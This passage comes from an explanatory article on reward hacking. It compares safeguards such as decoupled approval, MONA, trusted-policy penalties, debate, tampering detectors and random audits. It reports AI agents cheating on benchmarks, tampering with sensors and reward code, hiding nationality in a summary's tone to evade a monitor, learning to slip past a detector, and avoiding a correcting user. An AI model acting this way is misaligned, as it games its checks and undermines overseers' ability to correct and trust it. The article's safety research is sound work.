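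The record since 2025 doesn't fully support either of them. Byrnes expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon. More than a year later, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated in most of the successful runs that Luo and colleagues compared on one programming benchmark, though the rates fell sharply in the companies' next models. If the drop reflects a repair, the repair took longer than Byrnes expected. But the companies kept releasing more capable models while cheating was common, which counts against the claim that they had to solve reward hacking first.

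Another commenter argues that the danger depends on how capable agents are when patching stops working. If patching fails before agents can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in better solutions. If it fails long after that, they may already have used AI to find some. The danger is that it fails when agents can speed up AI research but cannot reliably help to make it safe. Byrnes's button could lead to this situation because an owner can check whether an agent has made money, but experts disagree about whether a proposed alignment method works. An agent rewarded for finding a method might therefore learn to convince the experts instead of finding one that works.

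## Which safeguards reduce reward hacking, and by how much?

Fixing a reward after spotting an exploit leaves unnoticed exploits in place. The simplest safeguard that doesn't depend on noticing them is to keep the agent away from the code that computes its reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that robotics researchers often do this physically, by separating the robot's workspace from the computers that calculate its reward. Isolating the code still leaves the reward's inputs exposed, since a fitness agent locked out of the server can reach the tracker and the user. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely against more capable agents, so they look for designs in which tampering gains the agent nothing.

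### Judging plans by today's reward function

An ordinary agent that can change its own reward function has a reason to do so, because it plans to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Θₜ is whatever reward function will be in force at each future time t. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative that they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At the present time k, the agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

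so it scores every future state with the function in force now. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. Suppose the fitness agent earns one point per thousand steps. It can coach the user to 8,000 steps a day, or it can neglect her, let her walk 5,000, and multiply the weight on steps by ten. An ordinary agent compares 8 points with 50 and changes the weight. An agent that uses today's formula compares 8 with 5 and coaches her.

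Such an agent might still resist correction, because it judges any change to its reward function by the current one. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent may try to preserve its reward function if it takes its own later behaviour into account. In their gridworld, the reward initially favours rocks over diamonds, and the agent walks around the user who would correct it and collects rocks.

The remedy is to make the agent plan as if it would keep following today's formula whatever happens. A possible change to the formula then doesn't affect its plans, so it has no reason to cause or prevent one. In the gridworld, this agent passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek her out, so it is corrected only if she is in its path.

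In a third design, the agent tries to satisfy the user's preferences and treats her feedback as evidence of what they are. It would go to the user as soon as possible. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate her forcefully to learn more, or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

These results come from causal diagrams and worked examples. Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work. They also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for instance, other people can inspect the reward function and the agent would gain their cooperation by changing it.

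None of these designs stops an agent from putting the tracker on a shaking machine, because today's formula would reward the false readings. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of raw sensor readings. An agent that knows the tracker is on a machine believes that the user has walked 2,000 steps, whatever the log shows, and receives a reward for 2,000. But the program that computes the reward must be able to interpret those beliefs. If it misreads the agent's beliefs in some states, the agent can earn reward by entering those states.

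### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval addresses tampering with feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training changes only the probability of the rated action. For example, a fitness agent might suggest a walk but ask the user how she would feel about a rest day.

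Suppose the agent coaches on half of all days and tampers on the other half. The supervisor gives coaching a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but on days when the agent tampers, the recorded rating is 10 points too high. The average recorded ratings are:

| | Coaching | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Supervisor rates an independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

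In the second row, questions about coaching and questions about tampering receive equally inflated ratings. Both averages rise by 5, so the average for coaching is still 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that this difference stays the same on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

The proof does not cover an action that improves only its own ratings. For example, an agent might persuade the user that persuasion is good for her. If tampering added 10 points only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 and coaching 1. But if the agent tampered on only 5 percent of days, tampering would average 0.5, and coaching would score higher. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can work beyond the cases their proof covers, as long as such actions start out rare.

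They tested it in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward or rating, and the agent can pick the blocks up. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, and moving the other falsifies every later one. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded value was ever off by more than 10:

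| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rating of the action taken | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

In rows with two figures, the first is from a version that learns the value of each action and the second is from one that adjusts the policy directly. The last row gives the result for complete isolation, where the 6 percent is probably accidental because moving the blocks earned that agent nothing.

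Most of the improvement comes from switching to ratings that cover an action's long-term effects and having the agent maximise these ratings one step at a time. An agent trained this way still throws the blocks around if it passes them on its way to an apple, but it does not travel to them in order to tamper. Decoupling removes much of this remaining tampering, and the better version of it lowers the rate to that seen with a secure reward.

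The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network that had already learned the task from a secure reward, so its ratings were nearly ideal. Real people would have to judge actions whose consequences they never see, and training took about 100 million steps. The method also doesn't help against gaming, because if the supervisor overrates midnight steps in the kitchen, the agent will learn to recommend them.

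### Short horizons with human foresight

Many exploits need preparation, such as blocking a camera now to collect a false reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop training from rewarding such preparation. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

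In MONA, the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. In ordinary training, a high reward at the end of a task makes all earlier steps more likely. Later rewards don't affect earlier steps in MONA, so a preparatory step becomes more likely only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

One of the three MONA tests is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. Pushing in one box as intended in 5 steps would earn 0.95. Blocking the camera with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole, in 20 steps total, would earn 1.80. Agents with long planning horizons learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

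The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded correct test cases without checking whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write test cases that all had the same correct answer, so poor code could pass them easily. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

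In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

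These tests are artificial. The language model tasks have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. The model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and an agent can still mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing.

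### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good long-term plan if nobody can see its merit in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. This objection is especially serious for Silver and Sutton, who want grounded rewards because they think human judgement made in advance holds agents back.

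Basing the approval on outcomes would avoid this drawback, but it brings reward hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because the fixed copy responded to the summary's tone. Delegating the prediction to experts is also somewhat risky. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward, and drive up the approval for cheating.

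MONA gives up less performance when overseers can see further ahead. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so a coach overseeing the agent could approve a training schedule she would never have thought of, and she can see why a rest day today might prevent an injury next month. Developers can compromise by letting the agent plan several steps ahead and using approval for everything beyond that. In the camera gridworld, longer planning horizons made the agent better at the task until they were long enough for it to discover the exploit. Even with quite inaccurate approval, some horizons gave good results without the exploit.

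Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most current exploits. They think its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks once developers can no longer do so.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A measure that works for ordinary behaviour may fail for behaviour that nobody has tried. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a trusted reference policy, such as a coaching programme already in use. A measured reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. This is narrower than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which counts any case where the proxy and the true reward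 rank two policies in opposite orders. Under Laidlaw's definition, an agent that games its measured reward but still achieves a higher true reward than the old programme is not reward hacking.

The safeguard is a penalty for spending time in situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches. Let μ(x) be the share of time that the new policy spends in situation x, including the action it takes there, and μ₀(x) the share under the trusted policy. The difference between them is

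χ² = Σ (μ(x) − μ₀(x))² / μ₀(x)

Dividing by μ₀(x) makes rare situations expensive. The penalty is λ√χ², and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives its strength as

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward under the trusted policy. The better the proxy, the smaller the penalty.

The formula follows from splitting the measured reward into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving to new situations can raise the average of the remainder by at most λ√χ². If the measured reward rises by more than that, the true reward must have risen too.

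Suppose daily step counts under the trusted policy have a standard deviation of 3,000 and a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, so that λ is 1,800. The agent considers two changes:

| Change | Share of days before | Share of days after | Gain in measured steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evening walks, at 6,000 steps each | 20% | 40% | 1,200 | 900 |
| Tracker on a machine that adds 10,000 steps | 0.1% | 50% | 4,990 | 28,400 |

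The reward from the walks outweighs the penalty for departing from the trusted policy, but the reward from using the machine does not. This penalty requires information only about how the trusted policy behaves, which includes almost never using machines, so nobody has to label them as cheating.

The KL penalties common in chatbot training usually compare the choice of action at each step, which can miss such a change. For example, a message that persuades the user to leave her tracker on a machine changes only one action but affects every later day. Laidlaw and colleagues compared action-based penalties with penalties on unusual situations in several of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had built to study flawed rewards. Penalising unusual situations led to a higher true reward in all of them. In some, the action-based penalty was hard to tune so that it prevented hacking and still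 allowed a real improvement.

The safeguard requires a decent trusted policy to start from, and developers have to train an extra network to estimate how far the new policy has moved from it. They must also estimate the correlation r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. If they assume r is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, the penalty will be about half as strong as it should be. The penalty is infinite for any situation the trusted policy never reaches, so this approach rules out most surprising discoveries, much as MONA does.

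### Better and more numerous verifiers

Both approaches limit the agent because its measure is unreliable, so a better measure would allow it more freedom. In the medical training by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger verifier greatly reduced false credit. Developers can also require several verifiers to agree. If three verifiers each accept 10 percent of wrong answers, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1 percent. But if all three miss the same 5 percent of wrong answers, at least 5 percent will still get through, and training will push the model towards those answers.

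Requiring all verifiers to agree also rejects more correct answers. If each of three verifiers independently rejects 5 percent of correct answers, the group rejects about 14 percent. Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that combining reward models mitigates reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

In debate training, two copies of a model typically argue for different answers in front of a judge, and the winner gets the reward. Each copy therefore gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Moya and colleagues also cite an August 2026 paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*, whose title is its main finding. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging.

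Debate could help the judge of a fitness agent, because one copy of the agent can point out a contradiction in the other's evidence, such as a resting pulse during a ten-mile run. The judge then has only one fact to check. This advantage disappears if neither copy has the evidence, or if the judge finds a false argument more convincing than a true one. Debate also requires at least two models to produce arguments for every decision, which makes training more expensive.

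### The vault and the camera

An agent that has faked its results may have the best information about what really happened. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how people could extract this information, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner sees only a camera feed. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the owner still sees a diamond, even though the system may have information showing that the real one is gone.

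The owner could train a reporter, an addition to the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". She can only train it on cases where she knows the answer herself. Two quite different reporters would give the same answers in those cases:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that states what the system knows | Reporter that states what a viewer would believe |
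|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty vault | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases resemble the first two rows, it is impossible to tell from them which reporter the owner has. The same problem arises in Cohen's argument, where past rewards fit both "reward comes from steps" and "reward comes from the log". It also arises for rewards based on an agent's beliefs, because the program that computes them has to extract what the agent believes about the user's steps, not what the log would lead someone to believe.

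### Testing whether several measurements are false at once

Roger and colleagues turned the vault problem into tests for language models. Each case in their four datasets has several measurements, like the three checks on the diamond. The measurements are always right in a trusted part of the data, but an untrusted part includes fakes, which are cases where every measurement is positive although the outcome is bad. A detection method has to separate the fakes from the real successes using the cases and their measurements, without seeing the true outcomes.

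Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target. An auditor consults the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the system plans to forge all of this evidence. Roger and colleagues made the task harder by including stories in which the profits are real but made by dubious methods, such as hacking, and stories in which somebody else tries to make a successful system look like a failure.

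A method's score is how often it rates a real success above a fake when given one of each, so guessing scores 50 percent. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, in the untrusted training data for the vault, 40 percent of cases are real successes and 10 percent are fakes. Someone who believed every set of positive measurements would be right 80 percent of the time without catching any fakes.

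The detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were not perfect. The researchers and GPT-4 created the fakes, so the tests show whether detection is possible when nothing is trying to evade it. An agent under training would look for fakes that the detector misses.

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never encountered the detector. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 percent. The new agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for ordinary training, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. It had learned to move each of the two blocks a little at a time.

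Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a finished agent. If half of all training runs produce an agent that tampers, and the detector misses a tenth of these but never rejects an honest agent, about 9 percent of the agents that pass will tamper, down from 50 percent before screening. This works only if the detector's results don't influence training. Developers who keep adjusting the training until an agent passes are also optimising against the detector, though much more slowly than a training algorithm would.

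### How large must the penalty be?

Developers can also check a random sample of cases thoroughly and penalise the cheating they find. Suppose that cheating adds 4,000 steps to a day's measure, and that they check 5 percent of days perfectly. An agent that they catch loses the extra 4,000 and pays a penalty P. On average, cheating brings

0.95 × 4,000 − 0.05 × P

An agent loses by cheating, on average, only if the penalty P is more than 76,000, which is 19 times the gain from a single successful cheat.

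Imperfect checks raise the figure, because the agent gets away with some of the cheating even on days that the developers examine. If a check recognises only 60 percent of cheating, the chance of getting caught falls from 5 to 3 percent:

| Share of days checked | Penalty needed if checks are perfect | Penalty needed if checks catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76,000 | 129,333 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 29,333 |
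| 50% | 4,000 | 9,333 |
| 100% | 0 | 2,667 |

False alarms raise the required penalty further, because they punish honest agents too and so reduce the advantage of honesty. If a check catches 60 percent of cheating but also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest days, a developer who checks 5 percent of days needs a penalty of 155,200 steps. An honest agent would lose an average of 776 steps a day to false accusations, about a tenth of the 8,000 steps it honestly achieves.

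Even a sufficient penalty may teach the agent nothing at first. With checks on 5 percent of days, an agent that cheats for 20 days has a 36 percent chance of never being checked, and training will have reinforced the cheating in the meantime. Very large penalties can also make training unstable. Uesato and colleagues blame instability in some of their runs on rewards about 300 times as large as usual. More frequent checks with smaller penalties would avoid both problems, but checks can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm that subtly alters how it calculates its profit. Selling all its assets would reveal their true value, but doing this regularly would cost the firm a lot of money.

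The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell which days the developers will check and that it has not tampered with the evidence they use.

Audits can also guide training without any penalty, as in Moya and colleagues' digit task. In their simpler simulations, pushing the model directly away from the errors the audits found at first reduced correct answers as well as hacks. The team solved this by removing the part of the push that changed the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts the same share of answers as before and never rejects a correct one, any drop in the share of hacks is matched by an equal rise in the share of correct answers.

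### What each safeguard covers

No safeguard covers all four kinds of reward hacking, so developers would have to combine several. In the table, "toy" means the evidence comes only from theory, small artificial tasks or simulations, and "untested" means the mechanism should help but none of the experiments described here tested it. The table omits telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, because this limits how far misbehaviour spreads but does not change the reward for each exploit.

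| Safeguard | Gaming | Sensor tampering | Reward-code tampering | Influence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the reward code | No | No | Yes, while the isolation holds | No |
| Planning with today's reward function | No | No | Yes (toy) | Only attempts to steer changes to the reward (toy) |
| Rewards based on the agent's beliefs | No | Yes, if a program can interpret the beliefs (toy) | No | No |
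| Decoupled approval | No | Untested | Yes, for recorded feedback (toy) | If it shifts all ratings equally (toy) |
| MONA | Multi-step exploits (toy) | Multi-step exploits (toy) | Multi-step exploits (untested) | Multi-step exploits (untested) |
| Penalty for unusual situations | Yes (toy) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stronger or multiple verifiers | Partly, in language model training | If the sensors fail independently (toy) | No | No |
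| Debate training | Partly, in training from AI feedback | Untested | No | Untested |
| Tampering detector | No | Partly, until an agent trains against it (toy) | Partly, until an agent trains against it (toy) | Untested |
| Random audits | Yes (toy) | Untested | Untested | Only if the agent cannot influence the auditor (untested) |
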